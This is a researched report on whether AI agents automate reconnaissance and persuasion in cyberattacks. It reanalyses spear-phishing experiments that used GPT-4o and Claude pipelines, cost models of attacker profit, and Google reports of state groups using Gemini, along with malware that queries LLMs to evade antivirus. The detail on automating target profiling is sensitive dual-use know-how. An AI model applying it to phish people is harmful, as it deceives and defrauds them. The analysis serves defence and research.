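# How attackers and defenders use frontier AI models in cybersecurity, and whether agents automate reconnaissance and persuasion

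## Reconnaissance, persuasion and the cost of targeting people

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, steal from or damage computer systems without the owner's permission. Some attackers get in through a flaw in software. Others use social engineering, which means deceiving or persuading someone into doing something that helps the attacker, such as revealing a password. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually an email meant to get the recipient to click a link, reveal a password or send money. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person or a small group, which requires first finding out who the targets are and whom they trust.

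For most of the internet's history, people did this preparation by hand. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, can now do a good part of it. It is easier to establish what these models can do for an attacker than how attackers actually use them.

### The stages of an attack

Defenders divide an intrusion into stages, together called the attack lifecycle. One common scheme, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses this scheme to examine which stages AI might make cheaper.

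Suppose a criminal group wants to steal from a building-supplies firm with 200 employees. It begins with reconnaissance, which means gathering information before the attack. The group learns the accounts clerk's name from the firm's website and reads about a new contract in a supplier's press release. Information collected from public sources like these is called open-source intelligence. The group also searches the firm's computers for a vulnerability, which is a security flaw in software.

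In weaponization the group prepares a fake login page and a pretext, the invented story that makes a deceptive message seem legitimate. If it had attacked the software instead, it would have needed an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. A flaw unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day. Delivery is when the email arrives, and exploitation is when the clerk believes it and types her password. During installation the group secures a way back into the compromised machine, and during command and control it steers the machine from outside. From there it may move to other computers in the same network, which is called lateral movement. Finally it acts on its objective and redirects a payment, or copies files and demands money for them.

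Reconnaissance and persuasion both recur in practice, although the formal sequence places reconnaissance at the start and persuasion at delivery and exploitation. Once the group can read the clerk's mail, it can do reconnaissance again with private material and write to her colleagues under her name.

### Advice and action

A chatbot can help at nearly every stage, but only by answering questions. A member of the group has to ask a question, read the reply, edit it, look up the next employee and ask again, so each new target takes more of their time.

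An agent is a model that uses tools to work towards a given goal over many steps, without a person directing each one. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, lists what agents add to text generation: they use tools such as browsers and scanners, plan and keep track of their work over many steps, and take actions that affect other systems. The software around the model, called scaffolding, supplies tools and memory and passes work between steps. An agent with a staff list and a web browser could in principle research all 200 employees while the group does something else.

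The line is blurrier than these definitions suggest. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with about 7,700 staff of a German university, run as part of its regular security training. Their software searched the web for each recipient's address, then used language models to summarise the results and write an email from the summary. Nobody wrote anything for an individual recipient, though the researchers reviewed the messages on ethical grounds. Yet people had fixed the order of the steps in advance, so this was hardly an agent, and tailoring emails on a mass scale may not require one. An agent could also adapt, for instance by noticing that a web page describes somebody else with the same name, or by carrying on the conversation when the target replies.

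### Reach against effort

Automation matters here for economic reasons that predate language models. Around 2010, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why only a small fraction of the nearly two billion internet users seemed to come to harm each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. His answer, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, was that most users never face most attacks, because attacks that require effort for each target cannot reach many people.

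Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gave the distinction a formal shape. Write C(N) for the cost of attacking N people. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of people raises the cost by much less than double:

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

Generic phishing is a scalable attack. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on one of Herley's talks, says that an attacker with infrastructure in place pays almost nothing extra to send ten million messages instead of five million. The cost of a non-scalable attack grows in proportion to the number of targets. Herley put spear phishing in this class because somebody has to research each victim.

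For a criminal after money, either kind of attack is worthwhile only if E[G] − C > 0, where E[G] is the average gain per attack, failures included, and C is now the cost per attack. Dinei Florêncio and Herley gave an example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. An attacker who does research therefore has to pick victims of well above average value, and there are few of them.

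The attacker also has to find the people worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 would both fall for the attack and yield a profit, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. By Bayes' theorem, the trait he uses to choose targets must then be (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500 times as common among the profitable people as among everyone else. Herley shows how demanding this is by comparing it with mammograms, for which the ratio is about 14.5 after decades of medical work. If attempts were cheap enough to break even with one success in 2,000, the required ratio would drop to 5. Cheap tailoring would therefore both save writing time and let an attacker profit even if he chose his targets badly.

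Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted something close to this in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that the most advanced spear phishing takes skilled labour at each step, from picking the target to studying her contacts and writing something plausible. They argued that automating some of this work could let attackers send spear phishing in bulk, be less selective about victims, and perhaps even work in languages they do not speak. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, connected the forecast to Herley's economics. He used OpenAI's models to write individual messages for more than 600 British Members of Parliament, at a fraction of a cent each. He never sent them, so his study shows the cost of writing such messages but gives little evidence of whether they would work.

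Czybik and colleagues measured both. Their outcome was the click-through rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a message.

| Type of message | Click-through rate | Effort spent on tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% | none |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% | none |
| Tailored by a model | 10.0% | about $0.03 per email |
| Tailored by people | 24.2% | about 7 minutes per email |

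The rows for people show the old trade-off, with clicks rising roughly sixfold but 100 emails taking nearly 12 hours of work. The model's messages fall in between in effect and cost almost nothing. They are still strictly non-scalable in Herley's sense, because each further target costs another three cents, but a cost that small no longer forces anyone to be selective.

### The concern as an argument

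The worry about AI and targeted deception rests on four premises.

1. A message tailored to its recipient succeeds more often than a generic one.
2. Labour is what stops attackers from tailoring messages to everybody.
3. Agents can do that labour for very little money.
4. Nothing else would hold attackers back once the labour is cheap.

If all of them hold, people and firms that were never worth an attacker's time should begin to receive the sort of attacks that only high-value targets used to get. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the end of a choice attackers have almost always had to make between attacking many targets and attacking a few in depth. Koch expects the same change for small and mid-sized companies, though his paper is a forecast based on other people's reports and has no new data.

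The best supported premise is that tailoring works, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Some of that gap must come from attackers saving their best work for valuable targets. In a smaller experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated tailored messages, against 12% in the control group. The university figures are more modest, and the near-tripling they show probably overstates the effect of tailoring, because all the model-tailored emails went to staff about whom the web search had found something. Other staff were sorted by the same measure of public information but got a generic message,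 and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the group and the message.

Wary recipients could weaken the effect further. Staff with the most public information about them clicked on the model's tailored emails about half as often as the rest. The researchers attribute this to the writing, because the model paraphrased more and drifted off the subject when it had more material. But the differences they measured in the text are small, and it is just as possible that prominent people have learned to distrust odd mail because they get a lot of it. If tailored deception became common, other people might also learn to distrust it.

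Labour may not be the limit for every attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI matters most where it eases a bottleneck, a stage that has been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. Easier research on targets changes little for an attacker whose main difficulty comes later. It may also change little for governments, so the premise that labour is the limit fits criminals better than spies. Carlini and colleagues exclude states from their analysis because states attempting sophisticated attacks already have the resources they need.

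Models invent facts and lose track of long tasks, which is a reason to doubt that agents can do the work. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested a Gemini model in early 2025, it solved about 11% of the challenges on information gathering and reconnaissance, but models have improved so much since then that the score is out of date. Carlini and colleagues give a better answer to the doubt, which is that an attacker can tolerate errors. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, he loses about 10% of his income. This is convincing for mass crime, but less so for an intruder who has one target and needs to stay unnoticed, because a single clumsy message can alert the defenders and end the operation.

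The weakest premise is that nothing else stands in the way. Message filters are one obstacle, although the commercial filter in the university experiment flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. The researchers thought a filter looking for reused sender names would have caught the campaign. An attacker who writes to thousands of people leaves this kind of trail even when every message is different. Other protections work after the recipient clicks, such as requiring a second proof of identity in addition to the password.

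Herley argues that turning access into cash is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief needs money mules, who accept the stolen funds and pass them on in a form that can't be recovered. Each mule can be used only once or twice, and in his view the supply of mules, rather than of passwords, limits the business. Herley (2012) adds in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that attackers also waste effort on false positives, the targets who yield nothing. Carlini and colleagues think models could make cashing in easier too, by searching each compromised device for whatever its owner would pay most to protect. They argue that this should become profitable, but they don't show that gangs have found it so.

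### Four kinds of evidence

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Uptake is what attackers or defenders actually do with AI, as opposed to what a test shows is possible.

Controlled experiments are the best way to measure uplift. Researchers send different messages to comparable groups and count the clicks, so they can tell what caused any difference. These experiments don't show whether any criminal works this way, and the rules that protect participants distort the results. Czybik and colleagues had to announce the training beforehand, which probably lowered the click rates, and they exempted their own server from the spam filter, which raised them. They also used models small enough to run on their own hardware, and didn't measure what people did after clicking.

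AI companies can see what real attackers ask their models to do, which experimenters cannot. They publish what they find in threat intelligence reports, often after banning the accounts involved. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, sorting their behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its account of the 2025 espionage campaign is another such report. These reports are direct evidence that attackers use AI models, but they are little help in estimating how often. Anthropic chose the 832 from a larger number of banned accounts because it knew enough about them to classify what they did, and nobody can count the users it failed to catch or those who run open models on their own hardware. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 cases from Google's threat researchers, which they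 describe as AI involvement in cyber incidents in their abstract and as attempts to use AI in attacks in their main text. The second description is more reliable, because a request to a model doesn't show what came of it.

Investigators of the victims' systems can establish whether an attack succeeded and what harm it did, which a provider often cannot. They use logs and leftover files to reconstruct how the intruder got in, where he went and what he took. But they cannot tell from an email who or what wrote it, and they have to guess at the role of AI unless the attacker leaves behind his tools or his conversations with a model. Attacks that victims never notice or do not disclose are missing from the record. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as saying that relevant data is also often classified, particularly data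 on the use of AI by states. According to TechInformed, the same report stated in early 2026 that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". Because so much goes unreported, this does not establish that none had occurred.

Population counts cover the most attacks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a paper on using language models to write spear phishing messages, cites a count by the security company Zscaler, which analysed more than two billion phishing transactions blocked in 2024. These totals can show whether phishing as a whole is growing, and they are a useful check on alarming single cases. But they mix careful attacks with crude ones, so if attackers switched from many generic messages to fewer good ones, the total could stay flat while the harm rose. Totals are even less useful for identifying causes. Hazell reports that the security company Darktrace saw a 135%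 increase in novel social engineering attacks among its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed it to the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but other changes that winter could also explain the increase.

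## The 2024 experiment in fully automated spear phishing

In 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen, Andrew Kao, Bruce Schneier and Arun Vishwanath ran a randomised experiment on spear phishing with 101 volunteers. Three of the five researchers were at Harvard Kennedy School. The group described the experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), and a journal version with a sixth author followed in February 2026.

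The fully automated emails, which 54% of recipients clicked on, did as well as emails by human experts and far better than adapted spam. The advantage over spam is well supported, but the evidence that the automated emails matched the experts is much weaker than it looks. In a later field experiment more than 70 times as large, people did much better than AI.

### How the experiment worked

The team recruited participants through flyers on and around university campuses and messages to university email groups, offering a $5 gift card or a donation. People who signed up stated their affiliation and field of work. On the form, the team told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Participants learned only afterwards that the team had sent phishing emails and recorded clicks.

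The researchers then randomly divided the volunteers into four groups. The control group received text adapted from real spam. The second group received an email that the researchers wrote themselves, following published guidance on persuasion, so they are the "human experts" in the results. An automated tool wrote the emails for the third and fourth groups, but for the fourth, two of the researchers could correct its research or wording before an email went out.

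An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web, starting from what the participant had entered, and read the pages it found until it had enough material, usually after two to five sources. It condensed the results into a profile, which might include the person's current projects and collaborators. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the profile into an email, and the tool sent it with a link unique to that recipient. Clicking the link opened a survey about why the person had trusted the message. No one worked on individual emails in the third group, although people had chosen the model, written its instructions and supplied the list of targets.

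The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else. This was a generous test of reconnaissance because participants had told the tool where they studied or worked and in what field, which the researchers acknowledge made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. Czybik and colleagues gave their software only an email address for each person, and it found linked public information for 4,010 of 7,741 university staff, or 52%. A criminal working from a company's staff page would probably have a success rate between the two, since the page gives the employer and often the job title.

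### What 54% means in a group of 26

The published percentages imply the counts below. The intervals use Wilson's method, which the journal version also uses for its error bars.

| Group | People | Clicked | Click-through rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
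| Automated with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For the fully automated group, p = 14/26 = 0.538, n = 26 and z = 1.96, the value that goes with 95%. The interval's centre and its margin on either side are:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.538 + 0.074) ÷ 1.148 ≈ 0.53

margin = z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.18

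The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. That whole range is above the control group's interval, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference between 14 clicks and three. The size of the advantage is still very uncertain, though. The preprint's abstract reports a 350% increase, or 4.5 times the control rate, but a standard interval for that ratio runs from about 1.5 to 14.

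The tie with the experts is harder to interpret. The two rates differ by less than half a percentage point, with an uncertainty of about 28 points either way. The tool could have been much worse or much better than the experts, and a sample this size would still often show a tie. The researchers calculated beforehand that 100 to 125 participants would be enough to detect a large effect, and this was enough for the comparison with spam. Reliably detecting a ten-point gap between the tool and the experts would have taken nearly 400 people in each group.

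Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up. The preprint suggests that the true rates might therefore be higher, since some people may never have checked their email. This is possible, but the researchers counted someone as active if they claimed the gift card or clicked, so a careful participant who read the phishing email, deleted it and forgot about the gift card would count as inactive. Dividing the clicks by 60 would exclude such people and overstate the click rate.

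### Two weak benchmarks

The researchers based the control email on spam from their own inboxes. Mail programs blocked early versions, so the team toned down the text until it got through. The final version mentioned a seminar, which made it somewhat relevant to a university audience. The team had expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click, but 12% did.

Click rates vary widely with the message and the audience, so results from one generic email are weak evidence about generic phishing as a whole. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a study of simulated phishing campaigns, describes a 2017 experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent eight kinds of phishing email to 7,225 undergraduates. The average click rate was 13.3%, but one message about course registration reached 37.3%. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), a single generic email drew clicks from 20% of the engineering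 and IT students who opened it and 74% of those in the arts, humanities and social sciences. Neither experiment involved AI or research on the recipients. A better generic email might have closed a good part of the gap that Heiding's team found.

The experts wrote one text for the whole group, about a research opportunity broad enough for any subject. They personalised it far less than the tool personalised its emails, yet it did just as well. The click rates therefore also give no sign that researching each person achieved more than one well-chosen message to all of them would have. The survey answers are a little more favourable to tailoring. About 40% of the answers in both AI groups named personalisation as a reason for trust, against about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The paper argues that one message works for 25 academics but would fail on a larger, mixed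 audience, which seems right, although the experiment's data do not show it.

There are two other reasons for caution. A formatting error affected the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, which makes the human benchmark less reliable. All the participants had also signed up to receive tailored emails from strangers, so the tailored messages may have looked like the marketing they expected.

The preprint presents the tie as a sign of rapid progress, since earlier studies had found that AI needed human help to match experts. One of these was *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), by a team that overlaps with this one. According to Czybik and colleagues, the best click rates in that experiment, which had 112 participants, were 44% for emails by GPT-4 and 79% for emails by people. Both rates were 54% in the later experiment, so the gap closed mostly because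 the human rate fell. Different people received different emails in the two experiments, so we can't learn much about the models from either change.

The researchers also compared the emails from the two years and would have left 71% of the 2024 emails unchanged, against 25% in 2023. Models surely improved over that year, but the 2023 figures are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that the researchers graded as few as four emails from 2023.

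### The university field experiment

The experiment by Czybik and colleagues is the most important check on these findings because it has the numbers that Heiding's lacks. 10.0% of recipients clicked on emails tailored by a model, 24.2% on emails tailored by a person, and about 4% on generic ones.

The headline comparison is skewed because only the 4,010 staff with public information could receive a tailored email. Of these, the researchers picked 100 at random for emails tailored by a person, set aside 600 for generic emails and sent model-tailored emails to the remaining 3,310. Comparing the tailored emails with those 600 generic ones is fairer because all the recipients had public information.

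Among people with public information available, 32 of 547 delivered generic emails led to a click (5.9%), compared with 330 of 3,177 delivered emails tailored by the model (10.4%). (The published 10.0% divides by emails sent, while the generic rates divide by emails delivered.) Tailoring by the model thus multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, with an interval from roughly 1.2 to 2.5. The paper's multiple is 2.74, but it includes emails written by people and uses generic emails to everybody as the baseline. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, gives 2.4, which compares the model's tailored emails with the generic one written by people. Personal detail may not explain all of the 1.8-fold increase, because the tailored emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones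 were a password notice and a staff survey.

People clearly beat the model here, since even the lower end of the interval on the 24.2% (17% to 34%) is well above the model's rate. The two experiments do not necessarily contradict each other, because their designs differed. Heiding's team tested leading commercial models against experts who wrote one text for everybody. At the German university, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes studying each target and two minutes writing, and competed against a chain of small models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. In a side trial with a few consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the small models did. Neither team compared a leading model with a person who researches every target, which would be needed to show that AI matches human spear phishers.

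The gap between the 54% and 10% click rates probably has more to do with the recipients. The volunteers in the American experiment expected tailored marketing, while the German staff knew that phishing training was coming and had been told to delete anything suspicious. BIFOLD concludes that click rates would be higher elsewhere. That is plausible for people without training or warning, but it doesn't justify expecting a rate near 54%.

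### Other tests of AI-written phishing

Larger studies have tested whether a model can write a phishing email as well as a person when neither researches the target. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on about 9,000 employees of a large public university, using emails of the kind an attacker sends from inside an organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues, the model's emails could match those written by people. They also cite a study by Weinz and colleagues with more than 36,000 participants, in which model-written emails did better than traditional formats in some cases. Together with Czybik and colleagues' own near-identical rates for the two generic emails, these results make it fairly safe to conclude that models write generic phishing emails about as well as people do.

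*Engineered Persuasion*, by Jerson Francia and colleagues at Brigham Young University, examines how much each additional personal detail contributes to a phishing email. They asked 180 working adults in the United States to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written using details about them. The first level of detail was the recipient's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague's name and a shared project. Each person was meant to see two emails at every level, but a few requests failed, leaving 1,436 ratings.

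Convincingness rose by 2.40 points per level on a scale from 0 to 100, or about seven points from the first level to the fourth. The odds that someone said they would open the link rose by 28% per level, roughly doubling over those three steps (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to an email raised suspicion.

These gains are modest, given that the participants supplied the facts themselves. An agent searching the web will get some facts wrong, and information about colleagues and internal projects is often not public. On the other hand, the participants knew that the emails were fake and AI-written, and people looking for flaws may notice a wrong detail that they would skim past when busy. The survey provides good evidence of why details help or hurt, but it can't reliably show how many people would click.

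*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, published in May 2026, tested thousands of emails that several models had written from public social media data. It compared them with real phishing messages collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Participants in a user study rated the AI emails better on all eight dimensions, and the emails aroused less suspicion. But real phishing emails are rarely tailored, so the study mostly compared tailored emails with untailored ones. A person who had read the same profiles might have written equally effective emails. The study again measured how people rated the emails, not whether they clicked.

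In 2025, Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested phishing emails on older people, who are frequent targets of fraud. The test involved 108 unpaid American senior volunteers and used nine emails generated with five chatbots, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. Two of the emails that drew clicks came from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. With only about a dozen clicks in total, these differences between chatbots mean very little. The test also cannot show whether AI made any difference, because every email came from a chatbot. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes the 11% as "successfully compromised", which is an overstatement because the volunteers clicked on a link and lost nothing.

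### Time, money and the claim of 50 times more profit

The case for worrying about automated phishing depends on cost at least as much as on click rates. To measure the labour saved, two members of Heiding's team researched four targets and wrote the emails without the tool. They spent an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds on research and 10 minutes and 10 seconds on writing, or about 34 minutes per target. When the tool produced a first draft and a human corrected it, the average fell to 2 minutes and 41 seconds, a saving of 92%. The reviewers changed the research in only 8% of cases and the text in 48%, and most of the text edits changed just one or a few words. Without any review, an email cost about four cents in model fees.

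The researcher at the German university, however, needed only seven minutes, compared with thirty-four. At $2.25 an hour, the average global wage that Heiding's team uses, seven minutes cost 26 cents, or about $1.08 per click. The German team's model emails cost three cents each, or about 30 cents per click, which is three to four times cheaper. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, the model emails are more than 50 times cheaper. The savings from automation thus depend heavily on what the attacker would otherwise pay for labour, and a gang with access to cheap workers saves much less than one paying American wages.

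The claim that AI raises profits by up to 50 times comes from a model of a phisher's income. In simplified notation:

profit per email = m · p · q − F − w · t

Here m is the money from one successful attack; p is the click-through rate; q is the share of clicks that turn into money; F is the fixed cost of an email; w is the hourly wage the phisher gives up; and t is the time spent. Heiding and colleagues set m at $136 from industry estimates. They had no data on q, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing: 7.9% for the best-performing industry, 2.35% for the median and 0.6% for the worst. For fully automated phishing, they set F at five cents and t at one minute.

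With the highest conversion rate and the global wage, an email earns 136 × 0.538 × 0.079 = $5.78. Subtracting five cents and the cost of one minute's work leaves $5.693. The authors estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120. The break-even audience is therefore:

N = 16,120 ÷ 5.693 ≈ 2,832 people

This matches the journal version, which also gives 9,878 for the median conversion rate and 45,860 for the lowest. The preprint's numbers are slightly higher because it used an average Russian wage. All of these numbers assume that 54% of recipients click. The right-hand column below replaces the 54% with the 10% from the German field experiment and keeps the other figures the same.

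| Share of clicks that turn into money | Break-even audience at 54% clicks | Break-even audience at 10% clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,300 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 69,500 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never |

In the last row, each email loses about half a cent. Automated phishing is still profitable in the other two rows, but it requires an audience the size of a town, rather than the medium-sized company that was enough under the original figures.

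The abstract's figure of 50 most likely comes from the preprint's table of hourly profits, which gives $338.60 for full automation and $6.10 for human experts in the most favourable case, a ratio of 55. The journal version uses a revised wage, which changes the profits to $341.90 and $9.40, a ratio of 36, but its abstract still gives 50. In several other scenarios the experts lose money, so the ratio is not meaningful. A summary listed under Kao's name on the forum LessWrong says that AI reduces costs by up to 50 times, which is a different claim from the paper's.

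Almost all of this advantage comes from the assumption that an expert spends 30 minutes on every recipient, although the experts in the experiment wrote one text for their whole group. Automation earns $5.69 per email and the expert $4.69, so the difference is enormous only per hour. The calculation also includes 15 minutes for each spam email, which makes ordinary bulk phishing unprofitable in most scenarios. If we follow Herley instead and treat spam as free to copy, automated spear phishing earns four to five times as much per email as bulk phishing at the highest conversion rate, which would still be a strong incentive to switch.

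The limits of click rates matter most when estimating profit, because a click does not hand over a password or a payment. Under the study's median assumption, 1,000 emails would lead to 538 clicks but only about 13 payouts. The researchers acknowledge that they left out the time needed to turn a click into revenue, and that profits are probably lower as a result. In the comments on *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, the team's LessWrong post about the experiment, a reader asked why scammers were not already fully exploiting the method. The reply was that it was "just a matter of time". Another possible reason is the difficulty of getting paid.

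### Catching the emails with a model

Heiding's team also tested whether models could recognise phishing. They assembled 381 emails, 363 phishing and 18 legitimate, and had each model rate how suspicious each one was from 0 to 100. A rating of 50 or more counted as a detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 353 of the 363 phishing emails, or 97.25%, and flagged none of the legitimate ones.

Claude's ten misses were all among the 53 conventional phishing emails, of which it caught 81%. It caught every email written by AI and all nine written by human experts. One might expect conventional emails to be easier to catch, and the authors say they cannot fully explain the result. The test set is less varied than its size suggests, since 301 of the phishing emails came from the team's own tool, and 250 of those were addressed to 50 invented people. Results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o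 flagged only 15% of the AI emails that had gone to real participants, and wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails.

The test's main weakness is that it included only 18 legitimate emails. Zero false alarms in 18 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, and a mail filter needs a rate far below that. The journal version cites an estimate that 1% of incoming mail is phishing. At that rate, a filter that catches 97% of phishing and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would stop 97 attacks and 99 legitimate messages in every 10,000 emails. The authors calculate that screening 1,000 emails with newer models costs between $3 and $9, and that this may already pay for itself in some circumstances. Their calculation includes the losses avoided and the price of running the model, but not the cost of blocking legitimate mail such as an invoice or a job offer.

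Claude often cited the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, and participants most often named the sender when explaining what had seemed wrong. Both may have been reacting to a limitation of the experiment, since the team had to send the emails from its own domains. An intruder who has taken over a colleague's account can send from that colleague's real address, so the 97% detection rate is weak evidence of how well a model would catch such an attack.

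## How state-backed groups used Gemini to study and approach targets

Evidence on whether spies use AI to choose and deceive people comes mainly from threat intelligence reports. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, has published a series of these reports on what government-backed groups asked Gemini, Google's AI model.

Between January 2025 and February 2026, the team moved from seeing AI as a help with routine work towards seeing it as a working part of live operations. The evidence for that shift is mainly a few pieces of malware. The groups' research on people changed much less, and Google linked only one group's searches to phishing of the same accounts.

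### Productivity gains in January 2025

For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google started with groups it already knew. Security researchers call such groups advanced persistent threats, or APTs, and often number them, as in APT42. Google matched technical traces of the groups' operations to accounts on the Gemini web application. Analysts, helped by a language model, then reviewed what the groups had typed.

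Groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and those from Iran and China used it most. Research on targets differed a good deal among the four countries the team covered in detail.

| Country | Groups using Gemini | Research on possible targets |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | more than 10 | defence experts and organisations, foreign governments, dissidents |
| China | more than 20 | the US military, American IT providers, government bodies in several countries |
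| North Korea | 9 | companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, the US and South Korean militaries |
| Russia | 3 | none reported |

Much of what the groups did with Gemini would have looked ordinary from other users, such as translating texts, fixing faulty code and asking for explanations of technical terms. Google concluded that AI let the groups work faster and in greater volume but had given them no new capabilities, and that it was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

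APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, accounted for over 30% of Iranian groups' use of Gemini. It used Gemini to research individual policy and defence experts and to write phishing material. But Google wrote that most of APT42's efforts went into known software vulnerabilities, so the 30% is a poor measure of how much the group studied people. Google didn't say how many accounts, questions or targets were involved, so APT42 could have looked up a handful of experts or several thousand.

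Some of the North Korean questions were about organisations that the same group had tried to attack with phishing and malware, so the questions were probably part of real operations. This doesn't show that the answers helped much, and when North Korean groups asked about South Korean nuclear plants, Gemini gave them facts they could easily have found with a web search.

### Malware that consults a model

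Ten months later, in November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) said that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". On the same day, Joyce (2025), the head of the team, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" it, a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

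A new kind of malware requests commands or code from a language model while it is running and uses what comes back, whereas conventional malware carries its instructions inside it. This leaves antivirus software less to recognise in the file itself, and the instructions can change from one run to the next. But the attacker depends on a connection to an AI service, which may cut off access or give a wrong answer.

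Google found APT28, a Russian government-backed group, using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025. The malware posed as an image generator while it queried Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents. It reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a model in a live operation.

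The commands were simple enough that a competent programmer could have written them in advance. The model probably gave APT28 some concealment, but there is little sign that it let the group do anything it could not do before. Google did not say how many computers PROMPTSTEAL infected or what it took from them.

The team also saw attackers use QUIETVAULT in operations. It steals developers' login credentials for two widely used software services, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. A third program, PROMPTFLUX, was experimental. Its developer meant it to have Gemini keep rewriting its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but had disabled the function meant to update it. The version Google found could not break into a network or device. The file names used with PROMPTFLUX suggested ordinary criminals. The team named no government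 behind either program, so only PROMPTSTEAL is evidence about state-backed groups.

Google's judgement also changed because it examined a wider range of evidence. In January the team had looked at use of the Gemini web application, while in November it drew on attacks and malware more broadly. PROMPTSTEAL used no Google model, so January's method would have missed it. In the November report, Google repeated that state-backed groups' use of Gemini resembled what it had found in January.

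Besides looking up experts, APT42 tried to build what it called a "Data Processing Agent", which would turn plain-language questions into searches of databases of personal information. Google said the intended uses included finding the owner of a phone number, following someone's travel, and listing people who had something in common. Unlike web research, such a tool could find people who had published nothing about themselves. Despite its name, it seems closer to a search tool than to an agent. Google disabled the accounts and gave no evidence that APT42 got the tool to work on real targets.

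### From searches to attacks

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, provides the most useful evidence on reconnaissance. The team said it had become better at connecting what groups asked Gemini with what they did afterwards. That connection is much stronger in some of the four main cases than in others.

| Group | Origin, according to Google | Use of Gemini | Attack connected with it |
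|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 | unknown | searching for email addresses and account credentials | phishing of the same accounts |
| Temp.HEX | China | compiling information on individuals and separatist organisations | none on the people researched, but a campaign against similar targets |
| APT42 | Iranian government | finding addresses, inventing personas and pretexts | none reported |
| UNC2970 | North Korean government | profiling companies, jobs and salaries | none reported |

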